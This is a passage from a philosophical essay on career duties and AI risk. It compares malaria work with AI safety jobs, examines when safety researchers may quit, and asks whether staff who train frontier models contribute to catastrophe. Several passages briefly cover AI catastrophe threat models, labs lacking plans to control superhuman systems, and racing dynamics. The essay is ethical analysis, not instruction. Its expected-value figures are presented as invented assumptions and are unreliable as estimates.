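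One explanation is that the prospect of a happy life gives people only a permitting reason. It can justify a couple in having a child who will be a burden to them, but it can't require them to have one. The prospect of a miserable life can give them a requiring reason not to have the child. If so, the far future might justify the manager in leaving her malaria work without requiring her to. Southan adds in a *Summary* of the paper that people who decline to work for the far future can't just play video games instead, because they may then have no excuse for neglecting people alive today. The manager wouldn't be neglecting them if she stayed in her malaria work.

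Greaves and MacAskill object that this sort of view would also count against a duty to act on climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who haven't been born, and any serious climate policy will change who they are, yet governments surely have to act. This is a real difficulty for Mogensen, although climate change also harms living people, and his view still allows duties to prevent future misery.

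An AI catastrophe in the next few years would also kill people who are already alive. Hiroko's case gives the manager no reason to discount their deaths.

### Counting only people alive now

The manager can leave future people out and compare how many living people she would save in each job. The figures here are invented, except those taken from earlier estimates. Her programme spends $7 million a year and, at $3,500 per life, saves 2,000 people. If she left and her successor saved 2 percent fewer, 40 more people would die each year, so she saves 40 lives a year by staying.

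Once she has an offer, the benefit of the AI job under the earlier method is 240,000 lives multiplied by the risk of a catastrophe and by the share of that risk the field could remove.

| Risk of an AI catastrophe | If the field could remove a tenth of it | If it could remove a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2,400 | 240 |
| 3 percent | 720 | 72 |
| 1 percent | 240 | 24 |
| 0.38 percent | 91 | 9 |

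If she would achieve this in one year, she should compare each number with 40, and the AI job does better in six of the eight cases. If it would take her ten years, the comparison is with 400, and the AI job does better in only two. The risks in the table range from Ord's one in ten down to the superforecasters' median. Those estimates cover many decades, so the ten-year comparison is probably fairer.

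Greaves and MacAskill suggest at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the spending would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bed nets, at $3,500 per life, would save more than three times as many lives per dollar. But 1 in 100,000 is a lower bound. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, AI safety would cost $1,250 per life and would be the better choice.

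Which job comes out ahead in these comparisons depends on the risk only because they leave out future people. If we count 10 million billion of them, even the 9 lives in the table become more than 11 million, and the AI job comes out ahead in every case. Anyone who says the manager must switch should therefore say whether the argument depends on people who don't exist yet.

Rodriguez says that people who return to such work later will know the world won't collapse before they finish. But the risk of an AI catastrophe only slightly reduces the value of malaria work. If there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will die soon, saving the 40 lives is worth about as much as saving 36 would be without that risk. Malaria also mostly kills small children, who lose more years of life than the average person would in a catastrophe.

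### Promises and experience

The manager has promised clinics that their nets will arrive before the rains. Her promise would bind her even if there were no general duty to help strangers. Such promises can be outweighed, as in Mogensen's example, where you may break a promise to meet a friend in order to save a life at great risk to yourself. But the manager doesn't have to break hers, because she can finish the delivery and train a successor before she leaves. If that takes three months, her promises delay the move but don't rule it out. A nurse whose patients would have no one else to treat them has a better reason to stay.

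The manager's experience matters more, and some of it would be useful in AI safety. Rodriguez gives the example of Anca Florescu, who had run operations at an education company for about fifteen years. But the manager also speaks two local languages and knows which officials can get a lorry through a flooded district. Her new employer would have no use for these skills, and her successor would need years to learn them.

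If the successor would save 10 percent fewer people instead of 2 percent, the health worker would save 200 lives a year by staying. Suppose also that only a tenth of her AI safety work, rather than three tenths, is work nobody else would have done. Every number in the table then falls to a third of its value. Even if there is only a year left, the AI job does better in just two of the eight cases. Her skills can therefore matter as much as a large disagreement about the risk.

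### Better evidence and longer odds

The evidence for bed nets is also much firmer than the evidence for efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe, which nobody can test in a trial. According to *Next gen LLINs with chlorfenapyr*, the charity evaluator GiveWell starts from five field trials from around the 1990s, in which nets reduced malaria episodes by 45 percent on average. It then adjusts that figure downwards.

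Greaves and MacAskill don't think aversion to unknown probabilities should matter much. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, but Greaves and MacAskill consider that preference irrational. Even if it isn't, they say, an altruist should care about uncertainty over how the world will go, rather than over her own effect on it. Nobody knows how likely extinction is already, so AI safety work needn't make the world's prospects more uncertain.

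This doesn't address a simpler worry, that guesses are often wrong. Someone who compares many causes and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one that has been overestimated, especially when there is little evidence to correct the error. That alone gives the manager good reason to reduce the AI estimates, though she can't say by how much. If AI safety's lead is large enough, it would still rank first after the reduction.

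She must also decide how far to gamble with other people's lives. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. They consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, though they tentatively conclude that it doesn't. They point out that society's chance of affecting the far future is well above one in a million. One in a million is roughly the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt on one. They admit that the case is less clear for individuals.

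On the most favourable figures in the table, the manager has a 3 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. It seemed callous to refuse to wade into the pond and press a button with the same chance of saving everyone, but wading in would only have muddied your clothes. Now suppose a child is drowning in the pond, and you have time either to pull him out or to press the button. Few of us would blame you for saving the child, even though pressing the button would save 2,400 times as many people on average.

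The manager's position is a little less clear than yours at the pond, because her estimate of 40 lives depends on a guess about her successor and she can't see the children. But she will very probably save somebody if she stays, and almost certainly won't prevent a catastrophe if she leaves. Someone who thinks she should always maximise the expected number of lives saved will tell her to go if that number is higher. If it is permissible to save the drowning child, though, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for her to stay.

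### The claims of people who are worst off now

Many of the families who use her nets are among the poorest people in the world. People often think that the badly off have stronger claims to help, and that she shouldn't abandon them for the sake of richer people in the distant future.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, gives a different reason to favour the living. He thinks people in the distant future already have rights against us. If we spend money on trivial benefits for ourselves instead of preventing terrible effects of climate change in two thousand years, we wrong them now, even if somebody solves the problem later. But he argues that their present moral status is lower than ours because they are only "expected persons", who will probably exist, and we care about expected persons only because we care about persons. Similarly, he says,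 the opportunity to educate people is valuable only because educating them is, so the opportunity is less valuable than the education.

Floris concludes that grave interests of future people can outweigh trivial interests of ours, but living people come first when the interests are equally weighty. On this view, if the same money could either prevent harm to future people or feed people who are hungry now, we should feed the hungry. This would support the manager if her new job would benefit only people in the distant future.

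Bed nets last for several years, so some of the children they protect haven't been conceived yet. Floris is writing about the distant future, but these children are also only expected persons, so his argument would apply to them too. It would be odd to count them for less when deciding how many nets to buy.

It also gives no priority to anyone among the living. An AI catastrophe in 2028 would kill the families in the manager's two provinces as well as everyone in California. To favour malaria work over preventing that, she has to argue that the worst off have stronger claims. If she therefore counts each life her programme saves as two, her 40 lives a year become 80. With a year left, this changes the result in only one of the eight cases in the table, the one in which the AI job would save 72 lives.

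## A safety researcher who left for poetry

Unlike the malaria manager, some people already work in AI safety and may want to leave it. Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic, left the company on 9 February 2026. He posted his resignation letter online, and news outlets in several countries reported that an AI safety expert was leaving to write poetry.

Sharma reprinted the letter in *Why I Left Anthropic* (2026). He had moved to San Francisco two years earlier, after finishing a doctorate, because he wanted to contribute to AI safety. He studied why AI models flatter their users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and helped put them into use. He also wrote one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Elliott's *AI safety boss claims 'world is in peril'* quotes Ethan Perez, another safety researcher,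 who called Sharma's work "critical to helping us and other AI labs" become much safer. Sharma had also mentored researchers outside the company, according to Agarwal's *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry* (2026).

He said he was leaving because he had achieved what he wanted to at Anthropic and thought the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also said he had repeatedly seen, in himself, the company and society, how hard it is for people to let their values govern what they do. He wanted to contribute in a way that felt true to his integrity, and to explore the questions that mattered most to him.

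"What comes next, I do not know," Sharma wrote. He felt drawn to writing that treats poetic truth and scientific truth as equally valid, and thought both had something essential to offer people who develop new technology. He hoped to explore a poetry degree and do more coaching and community building, but planned a period of silence first. Elliott wrote that he was taking a poetry degree, which made his plans sound more definite than they were. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'*, reported that the safety team constantly faced pressures to set aside what matters most, though Sharma had written this about the organisation as a whole. CNN (2026) counted him among a wave of AI staff who left with public warnings.

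Outsiders can't tell whether Sharma's new work will do less good than his old work, and he plainly hopes it will contribute something. But his resignation raises the general question of whether it is wrong for someone who already does AI safety work to leave it for something less useful. Suppose a different researcher has spent eight years building safeguards against the misuse of AI models and wants to leave to compose operas. She doesn't claim that her operas will make anyone safer.

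### The nurse's aide who wants to play poker

Carbonell's 2013 article, the source of Life Path Freedom, is mainly about a puzzle that this researcher would face. Jimmy, a nurse's aide in a nursing home, decides to quit and play online poker. This could be wrong for many reasons. His children might go hungry, or a big win might tempt him to buy a speedboat instead of flood insurance. Playing poker for money might be illegal. He might walk out just after disconnecting a patient's ventilator tube to clean it. Carbonell sets these reasons aside because each depends on a duty Jimmy would have in any career. The remaining reason is that nursing is a morally better career than poker.

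According to the principle she calls Quit at Any Time, that isn't enough to oblige Jimmy to stay. Other things being equal, people may leave a career or life path whenever they like, even for a morally worse one. Jimmy would still have moral reasons to stay, and his friends might think less of him for leaving, but he would do nothing wrong.

This doesn't strictly follow from Life Path Freedom, since someone free to choose a career might still have to stay in it once she had started. But Carbonell thinks people believe both principles because they want to be free to shape their own lives. The freedom to choose a career would be worth little if nobody could ever leave one. She adds that we often glorify quitting. In 2010, after a stressful flight, a JetBlue flight attendant took a beer from the drinks cart and left the plane by the emergency slide, and people treated him as a hero.

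### The surgeon who wants to study French literature

This conflicts with the Burden of Expertise, the principle that people have certain moral duties because of what they know, can do or have experienced. Suppose a man collapses on a railway platform and you are the only bystander. You don't know how to resuscitate him, so you have no duty to do it. Later that day you happen to take a first-aid course at work. On your way home another man collapses, nobody else on the platform knows what to do, and this time you must help.

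Carbonell thinks that knowing how to do something creates a duty only where the other moral reasons for doing it are already nearly decisive. Someone who knows how to steal a car, for example, has no duty to steal one.

Carbonell's main example is Roz, a 39-year-old children's heart surgeon who is the best in her region at repairing a rare defect. Without her, some children might die on the way to distant hospitals. Roz likes her work and isn't burnt out, but she also loves French literature and wants to leave medicine for at least several years to do a doctorate and write a book. Carbonell thinks Roz must stay. If Roz left, her colleagues might call her selfish, although they wouldn't say that of someone who had studied French literature since college.

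If Roz is permitted to quit at any time, she can quit now and escape the duty just by leaving. But if she has the duty, she isn't permitted to quit now. So at least one of the two principles must be revised or rejected.

This conflict arises only if expertise can require someone to carry on for years. The first-aid case doesn't create it, because helping the man on the platform takes a few minutes, and a paramedic could do it and still resign that evening. Whether expertise can require more depends on cases like Roz's, and Carbonell concedes that judgements about her may differ and doesn't use her case to argue for the principle. Someone who thinks the lifeguard may refuse ten years on the beach could accept all the short duties that knowledge creates and still think Roz is free to leave. Roz does have a weaker excuse than the lifeguard, though, because she would only have to keep doing a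 job she likes, without moving house or taking a pay cut.

### Leaving without blame

Carbonell keeps the Burden of Expertise and narrows the freedom to quit. Under the principle she proposes instead, Quitting Without Blame, someone whose expertise binds her must first meet her existing and immediate obligations. Roz, for instance, has to perform the operations already in her diary. After that she may leave if she does one of two things:

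- She moves to work in which she can have about as much moral impact.
- She makes sure that a comparable substitute takes over.

Roz could therefore leave to run a large vaccination programme as soon as her diary was clear. But she would have to find another surgeon before leaving to write a book on French literature that a few dozen people might read. If Jimmy's nursing skills have given him duties of this kind, he too has to find a replacement before he turns to poker, although that is probably much easier for him than for Roz.

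Stronger duties can override the duty to stay. Carbonell imagines Eve, an astronaut with special training in repairing part of the International Space Station. Eve can't drop out of a mission just because she would rather be an ice skater, but she can if her only child becomes gravely ill.

The researcher who wants to compose operas would satisfy the first condition by moving to another employer that does similar safety work. Joe Benton seems to have done something like this. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that he had left the company and would soon join METR. Composing doesn't satisfy the first condition, so the researcher would have to find a successor.

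Making up for her departure could be difficult. Suppose she persuades a good researcher at another safety organisation to take over her post. That fills the gap on her team but leaves one at the other organisation. In the same way, if Roz recruits a surgeon from a hospital 500 miles away, the children there lose theirs. The researcher would need to find someone who would otherwise have done much less useful work, perhaps a newcomer whom she trains herself. Carbonell admits that having to spend three years training a replacement would make a person less free. So the fewer people who can do the work, the longer an expert who wants to leave may have to stay.

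### An engineer who recommends films

A machine learning engineer who trains models to recommend films has never done safety work, so he has none to quit. But he has relevant knowledge, and Carbonell thinks knowledge can create duties outside a person's present job. Her example is Peggy, who wrote her dissertation on rival tribes in Waziristan, a region on the border of Pakistan and Afghanistan. Peggy has since moved on to other subjects and is happily teaching at a small college when the US State Department asks her to spend a year advising on how to make peace in the region. She would rather teach, but feels she has to accept.

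Rodriguez also asks for a year. But plenty of people can train a model, while nobody else has exactly Peggy's expertise. Carbonell thinks Peggy would have no duty to go if many comparable experts were ready to go instead.

Even fairly common skills can create duties when too few people are using them. After Hurricane Sandy flooded basements in New York in 2012, licensed electricians were scarce. One told a reporter that he was working sixteen hours a day because refusing a job would leave people without heat at the start of winter. Carbonell also thinks a person can have such a duty without being the only one qualified, so long as nobody else has stepped up. Other people's shirking doesn't seem to her to weaken the duty of those who could do the work. Murphy would disagree, given his principle of fair shares.

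So whether the film engineer has a duty depends partly on whether other able people are waiting to take jobs in AI safety, and partly on whether he had a nearly decisive reason to help apart from his skills. The electrician knew that a particular family would get its heating back, whereas the engineer has a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe. If that chance is too small to require a change of career, knowing how to train models won't make it large enough.

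### When expertise begins to bind

Where possible, Carbonell ties these duties to public thresholds, such as passing the bar exam or graduating from medical school. Everyone knows what a first-aid certificate is for, so it is reasonable to expect someone who has one to offer help.

But AI safety has no clear threshold like the bar exam. In such fields, Carbonell says, duties arise one at a time, whenever someone learns how to do something that she already had nearly decisive reason to do. The researcher will have acquired many of these duties in eight years. If she is the only person who knows how a certain safeguard can fail, she surely has to explain it to someone before she leaves to write operas.

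People who are still training acquire such duties only if no fully trained person is available and helping wouldn't stop them from finishing. Carbonell imagines a third-year medical student on a month's placement in a rural area that badly needs doctors. The student may have to work extra hours, or come back in her next vacation, but she needn't leave medical school and move there, because if students had to do that, nobody would ever become a doctor.

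On this view, a doctoral student in machine learning might have to spend a week testing a dangerous model, but wouldn't have to drop out to do it. That exemption makes sense only if she will finish her doctorate in time to use it, and on a very short timeline she wouldn't.

### A skill that would be easy to learn

Carbonell denies that a student choosing a subject can be required to acquire expertise by the duties she would have once she had it. Her example is Esther, a law student in Minnesota, where tens of thousands of Hmong refugees live. If Esther took classes in a Hmong dialect and became reasonably fluent, she would have a duty to volunteer at her law school's clinic, which has Hmong clients who can't get help elsewhere.

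Carbonell gives two reasons for doubting that Esther has to take the class. One is that the situation may change while she studies. Carbonell suggested in 2013 that Apple or Google might release a translation tool so good that nobody needed interpreters. Someone who starts a degree now to do AI safety research faces a similar doubt since, according to Benton, the leading companies are racing to build AI that can improve itself. The other reason is that Esther could learn countless useful things, and morality would be unreasonably demanding if she had a duty to learn each of them.

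These are good reasons to reject a duty to study whatever would be most useful, but they seem much weaker when a skill is easy to learn. Suppose a mathematics student has room for one more course and can choose between testing AI models and the history of chess. She would enjoy them equally and find them equally easy. A nearby group badly needs testers and has promised her a summer job if she takes the testing course.

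In this case, there is little doubt that she could use the skill. She also can't object that there are countless other things to learn, since she will spend the afternoon on one of these two courses anyway. We expect people to learn simple skills in other situations too. If your father lives with you and has a weak heart, and your employer offers a free first-aid course during working hours, you probably ought to take it.

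Carbonell could agree, because she denies only that Esther's future duty creates a present one. She says any reason to learn comes from what the refugees need. The mathematics student may then have a duty to take the testing course for the same reason she must pull a drowning child out of a pond: she can help at almost no loss to herself.

If expertise obliges people to use it, however, then by taking the course she would give up some of her freedom to do something else later, as well as a Tuesday afternoon. So the stricter the obligation, the better her excuse for not acquiring the expertise. That is an awkward result, because skipping a class so that nobody can ask her to help seems rather like crossing the road to avoid a person who has fallen over.

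### Whether the duty punishes people who trained

Suppose Roz is a surgeon who has saved ten children a year for seven years, while her equally gifted brother has always studied French literature. On Carbonell's view, people can fairly blame Roz if she gives up surgery to study literature too, but they can't fairly blame her brother for never having saved anyone. Carbonell thinks Roz has to continue because of the years in which she became so good at saving children, whereas on Cullity's aggregative approach, what she gave up to save those seventy children would give her a stronger claim to stop.

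Carbonell raises the worry that her principle punishes excellence. She replies that Roz needn't have the morally best career, so Life Path Freedom still holds. She also thinks it isn't so bad if people who can lessen suffering ought to keep doing so. This reply makes her principles consistent, but it hardly shows that it's fair for Roz to have less freedom than her brother.

Some professional training comes with duties. Graduates of the US Military Academy at West Point owe at least five years of active service in return for a free education, but they agree to this in advance and know when it will end. Roz never agreed to anything similar, and at 39 she could have twenty-five years as a surgeon ahead of her. A duty would be much easier to defend if it lasted a few years and students knew about it when they enrolled.

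Such duties might also discourage people from training. Suppose that 100 people would go into AI safety if they felt free to leave, and would stay for an average of ten years, giving the field 1,000 years of work. If they all believed that their expertise would oblige them to stay, those who joined might stay for an average of fifteen years. But if forty of them decided not to join, the field would get only 900 years of work. The field would gain only if fewer than a third decided not to join.

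The duty may still exist, since people can have duties that it would be better for them not to know about. But Carbonell protects trainees partly because duties that kept anyone from becoming an expert would be self-defeating, so she has some reason to worry about duties that keep people from enrolling.

The problem also affects Rodriguez's assurance that people can go back to their old work. Suppose the engineer who writes billing software spends 2027 testing AI models and becomes very good at it. If the danger remains, on Carbonell's view she can't return to billing software until she finds a comparable tester to replace her. If she knew this beforehand, she might sensibly decline the first year of testing.

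Quitting Without Blame is most convincing on the duty to leave responsibly. A researcher needs a few months at most to finish what she promised, explain her work to her colleagues and give them time to replace her, and they could fairly blame her if she did none of this. Requiring her to stay until she finds a comparable substitute is much harder to justify, because that could take years.

### When the expert is exhausted

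Exhaustion would change the case, so Carbonell specifies that Roz isn't burnt out. A duty that comes from expertise may lapse if a person can't fulfil it while reasonably maintaining her mental health, financial security or family relationships. Suppose Peggy receives death threats at the State Department. They will probably come to nothing, but she can't sleep. If she can no longer do the job properly, she has no duty to do what she can't. If she still does it well but is suffering terribly, the duty may lapse because that is too much to expect of her.

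The second possibility matters because exhausted people can keep doing good work for a long time, so their colleagues may see no reason for them to stop. If people need only do what they can while reasonably maintaining their health, they can leave before they collapse. Otherwise the most conscientious people would suffer the most, since they would hold on the longest.

If three months off would restore an exhausted researcher, her exhaustion might excuse her from the work for only those three months. But if she has already come back twice and become ill again each time, she has good reason not to try a third time. While she is excused, it doesn't matter how useful her new occupation is, so she can compose operas or rest.

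Outsiders can rarely tell whether any of this applies. Sharma wrote that he would rest and reflect, but he didn't say whether he was exhausted, and he had no obligation to tell the public. Breaking a duty in Carbonell's sense makes blame fitting, so people who don't know why a researcher left have good reason not to blame her.

### If the operas are a success

In a 1976 essay, Williams imagines a simplified version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will be any good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* quotes Williams's conclusion that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself". Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, explains that this claim is more limited than it sounds. Success would give Gauguin a basis for thinking he was justified, but his family could still complain.

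If the researcher's operas turned out to be masterpieces, she might similarly look back and think she had been right to leave. That should be easier for her than for Gauguin, who, as Lang notes, abandons his own family rather than duties to strangers. But the people her safeguards would have protected could still have a complaint. Success would also come too late to help her decide. Very few people who leave their jobs to compose write a masterpiece, and on Carbonell's view she must already meet the conditions for leaving when she goes.

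Williams also distinguishes two ways Gauguin could fail. If he reaches Tahiti and paints badly, he was wrong about himself, and his choice was unjustified. If his ship sinks on the way, he merely lacks a justification, because he never finds out whether he was right about himself. An AI catastrophe soon after the researcher left would be like the shipwreck, since she would die without knowing whether she could write a good opera.

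## A researcher who quit building AI models

Jacob Coxon left work that made AI more powerful, whereas the researcher who wants to write operas would be leaving work meant to make it safer. Coxon is 27 and spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast quantities of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then, in 2026, at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. In September 2026 he resigned and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, according to *'Gambling with our lives'*, an AFP story in The Korea Times. He accused both of racing towards superintelligence that can improve itself, and of gambling with people's lives.

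Coxon judged OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has not internalised the civilisational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes and were making a genuine effort, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon himself thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans unless governments step in or the companies slow down together.

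### Colleagues who share the fear and stay

Some of his colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. That is his own estimate, although the newspaper's summary box attributes it to Anthropic. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet to ensure that an AI system more capable than people would obey them. He thought the risk from current models was low.

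Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, replied to Coxon in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. He thinks developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise misuse the technology or develop it less safely.

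Coxon largely agrees with his colleagues Hubinger and Marks about the danger. But they work on safety, while he trained the models, so it may be permissible to stay in their jobs but not in his.

### Harming and failing to help

The engineer who writes billing software does nothing to make an AI catastrophe more likely; at worst, she fails to help prevent one. Someone who trains the most advanced models may be helping to cause the danger, and most moral views treat the duty not to contribute to harm as stricter than the duty to help others and less sensitive to how much a person would lose. Losing a third of her pay might excuse the engineer from joining a safety organisation, but a similar loss wouldn't excuse a factory owner who kept leaking poison into a river. Pummer's permissions likewise don't cover causing serious harm.

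A strict consequentialist denies that this difference matters in itself, and would weigh a pretraining researcher's options the same way as the engineer's. People who think it does matter needn't think the duty is absolute. MacAskill uses the example of bombing an ammunition factory to shorten a war, knowing that the bombs will kill some civilians. It doesn't seem right to kill 100 civilians this way to save 101 others, but it may be right if the raid would save far more.

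The duty not to contribute to harm is also much narrower than a duty to work in AI safety. It rules out one kind of job and leaves a person free to do others, such as teaching or writing billing software. The demandingness objection and appeals to the freedom to choose one's own life path are therefore much weaker here. An employee whose visa depends on her job, or whose child is ill, could reasonably take several months to find another job, but these circumstances would not justify staying for years.

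### Contributing to a danger that others create anyway

Pretraining researchers may be doing wrong even if they never cause an AI catastrophe, just as a drunk driver does wrong even if he gets home without hitting anyone. Sober drivers also put other people at some risk, but we accept this because the risk is small and most of the people exposed to it benefit from cars and also drive. Most people may benefit from AI too, but a more than 10 percent risk of killing everyone is not small, and hardly anyone outside the companies had a say in it.

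It is harder to decide whether one employee contributes to the danger when the company would carry on without her. There are at least two tests:

- **Difference:** she contributes if her work makes a catastrophe more likely than it would have been without her.
- **Participation:** she contributes if her work is part of what brings the catastrophe about, even if somebody else would have done the same work.

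The difference test can't be the only test of whether someone contributed to a harm. Suppose six people push a car off a cliff with a man inside, when four would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died without their help, but surely all six helped to kill him. Goldman's account of voting also implies that a person can help cause an outcome that would have happened without them.

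The participation test is too broad unless we limit it, because it also covers the cook in the company canteen and a customer whose subscription helps pay for the next model. One reasonable limit is how directly the work adds to the danger. The cook's work is not specific to AI, whereas pretraining is a large part of what makes a new model more capable than the last. Some jobs are hard to classify this way, but Coxon's old job clearly adds to the danger directly enough to count.

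The difference test is also stricter than it sounds, because speeding up AI even slightly could do a lot of harm. Suppose each year of delay would lower the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point, because people would have more time to learn to control AI. With 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save 80 million lives in expectation. The table shows how many lives shorter delays would save.

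| Delay | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| One day | 219,000 |
| One hour | 9,100 |
| One minute | 150 |

On these figures, a researcher who brought superintelligence forward by an hour would do more expected harm than the engineer could do good by accepting her safety job, even on the higher assumptions, under which she would save an expected 2,400 lives. But the one percentage point is invented, and delay would also postpone any medicines AI might discover. Speeding up a company well behind its rivals might not bring superintelligence forward at all.

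The case is less clear for the statistician who was offered a safety post at a company she wants to stop. Her tests wouldn't make the company's models more capable, but they might help it release the models sooner. Her best defence is that her tests could stop the release of a dangerous model or lead to changes in it. That defence is weak if managers ignore the results. According to Rodriguez, researchers who ran safety tests on OpenAI's model Astra told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

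### A petrochemical engineer and her replacement

MacAskill's article on career choice gives the most careful defence of taking a job that someone else would do anyway. Sophie, the graduate who could have been a charity doctor, can instead work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give away much of her salary. MacAskill calls such a career morally controversial. He doesn't defend careers he calls reprehensible, such as working as a hit man, even for people who would donate everything they earned.

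He worries that Sophie might resemble a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the patient's organs to save five others. He describes two conditions under which she doesn't.

1. **Nobody is worse off because she took the job.** If Sophie refuses it, another engineer will accept, and the company will probably emit at least as much carbon dioxide. Each tonne harms people all over the world slightly, whoever is responsible for it. So Sophie makes nobody worse off, and her donations help some people. MacAskill thinks that if the people whom climate change will hurt most knew all this, every one of them would ask her to take the job.
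2. **She doesn't intend the harm, and enough good comes of her taking the job.** A trader who speculates on wheat may harm different people from those her replacement would have harmed, so she fails the first condition. She can still be justified if she causes less harm than the replacement would have, or if her donations do far more good than her trading does harm.

A pretraining researcher seems to fit the first condition well in one respect. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone no matter who built the model, so replacing her wouldn't change who the victims were. If she works no faster than her replacement would, and gives her salary to a malaria charity, she apparently harms nobody and helps some people.

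But she probably does work faster than the person who would replace her. Like Sophie's charity, AI companies try to hire the best candidate. If they succeed, the next-best candidate would improve their models a little more slowly, so everyone in danger has a reason to hope that he gets the job instead. He may also join a rival company if she takes the job, which would give the industry an extra researcher.

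MacAskill suggests that Sophie might cause lower emissions than her replacement because she cares about the climate. A researcher could similarly try to slow her company down, but if she did it by secretly training worse models, she would be cheating her employer and might soon lose her job.

If she does speed up the work, she has to rely on her donations to make up for it. At $3,500 per life, she would have to give about $530,000 to save as many people as she endangered by bringing superintelligence forward by a minute, and about $32 million for an hour. MacAskill accepts that doing harm counts for more than doing an equal amount of good, so she would have to give much more than this. A well-paid researcher could perhaps afford it if her whole career made only a minute's difference, but almost certainly not if it made an hour's difference.

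MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. MacAskill thinks anyone who objects to working for an immoral organisation will find it extremely difficult to explain why Schindler acted well. But it isn't so difficult in this case, because Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another owner would have, and he saved many people from being murdered by the regime he supplied. A researcher who trains the best models she can and keeps her salary does neither.

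### Influence from inside

Another defence is that worried people can make a company more careful by working there. In a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) argued that insiders can do some useful things that outsiders can't, such as encouraging the industry to regulate itself. A reader called Larks replied that humanity's best hope depends on AI workers coming to care about safety, so it is good for effective altruists to work among them.

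There is some evidence that AI companies listen to their staff. Rob Wiblin, who like Rodriguez hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are afraid their employees will conclude that their employers are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people.

This defence works much better for some employees than for others. A head of safety who can delay a release has a good case for staying, but a junior researcher who spends forty hours a week making models more capable and one hour a month raising concerns has a weak one, because her influence would have to outweigh the rest of her work. If senior staff are the most worried, as Marks says, then having worried people in influential positions evidently isn't enough to make a company stop, though it may have made some companies more careful.

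The influence Wiblin describes also depends on people like Coxon, because managers have little reason to fear that their staff will leave if nobody ever does.

An employee may also misjudge her own influence, particularly if she owns shares that are about to become valuable. Zvi's *AI #195* listed a pledge by Coxon to donate his equity on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares were due to go on sale to the public. Giving up the money removes one reason to doubt someone's motives, though it doesn't make him right about AI. Someone who stays could remove some of the doubt by writing down what she expects to change in the next six months and later checking whether it did.

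### Whether a careful company should lead

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it couldn't control their risks. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. According to *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026), Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, later titled an article "You can't do safety from second place".

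The argument could be sound. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10 percent if a careful one does. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls from 20 to 15 percent. But another strong competitor also makes everyone else hurry. If the extra haste adds more than five percentage points, competing increases the overall risk.

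Nobody knows how much Anthropic has sped up the AI race, and the people who work there aren't neutral judges of it. People at other companies can also tell themselves that they are the careful ones. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. She thinks no company wants to slow down first, because every week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. So they may all race even if they would all prefer not to.

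A lead also helps only if the careful company can use it. Hubinger says Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for controlling AI that surpasses humans. Anthropic could use a lead to gain time to find one, but it would have to slow down while its rivals caught up, and it no longer promises to do that.

Even if Anthropic is right to compete, it doesn't follow that anyone may do any job there. A defender of the company would still have to show that it is better with this researcher doing this job.

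### Signing a letter and going back to work

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 technology industry employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI. By October, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, according to Shapira.

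Signing it and then going back to work isn't necessarily hypocritical. A rich woman can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money, because she wants everyone to pay. Similarly, an employee may think a slowdown will help only if every company joins in.

But taxes are a way of helping people, and we are usually stricter about harm. If a factory owner campaigns for a ban on dumping waste in a river, we expect her to stop dumping in the meantime, even if the factories upstream continue. She could reply that the river is already so poisonous that her waste makes no difference. That might be true, but then it is the replacement argument, not her campaign, that excuses her.

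Coxon also wants a coordinated slowdown, so he agrees with the people who signed about what governments should do. They disagree about what they themselves are morally permitted to do until the slowdown happens.

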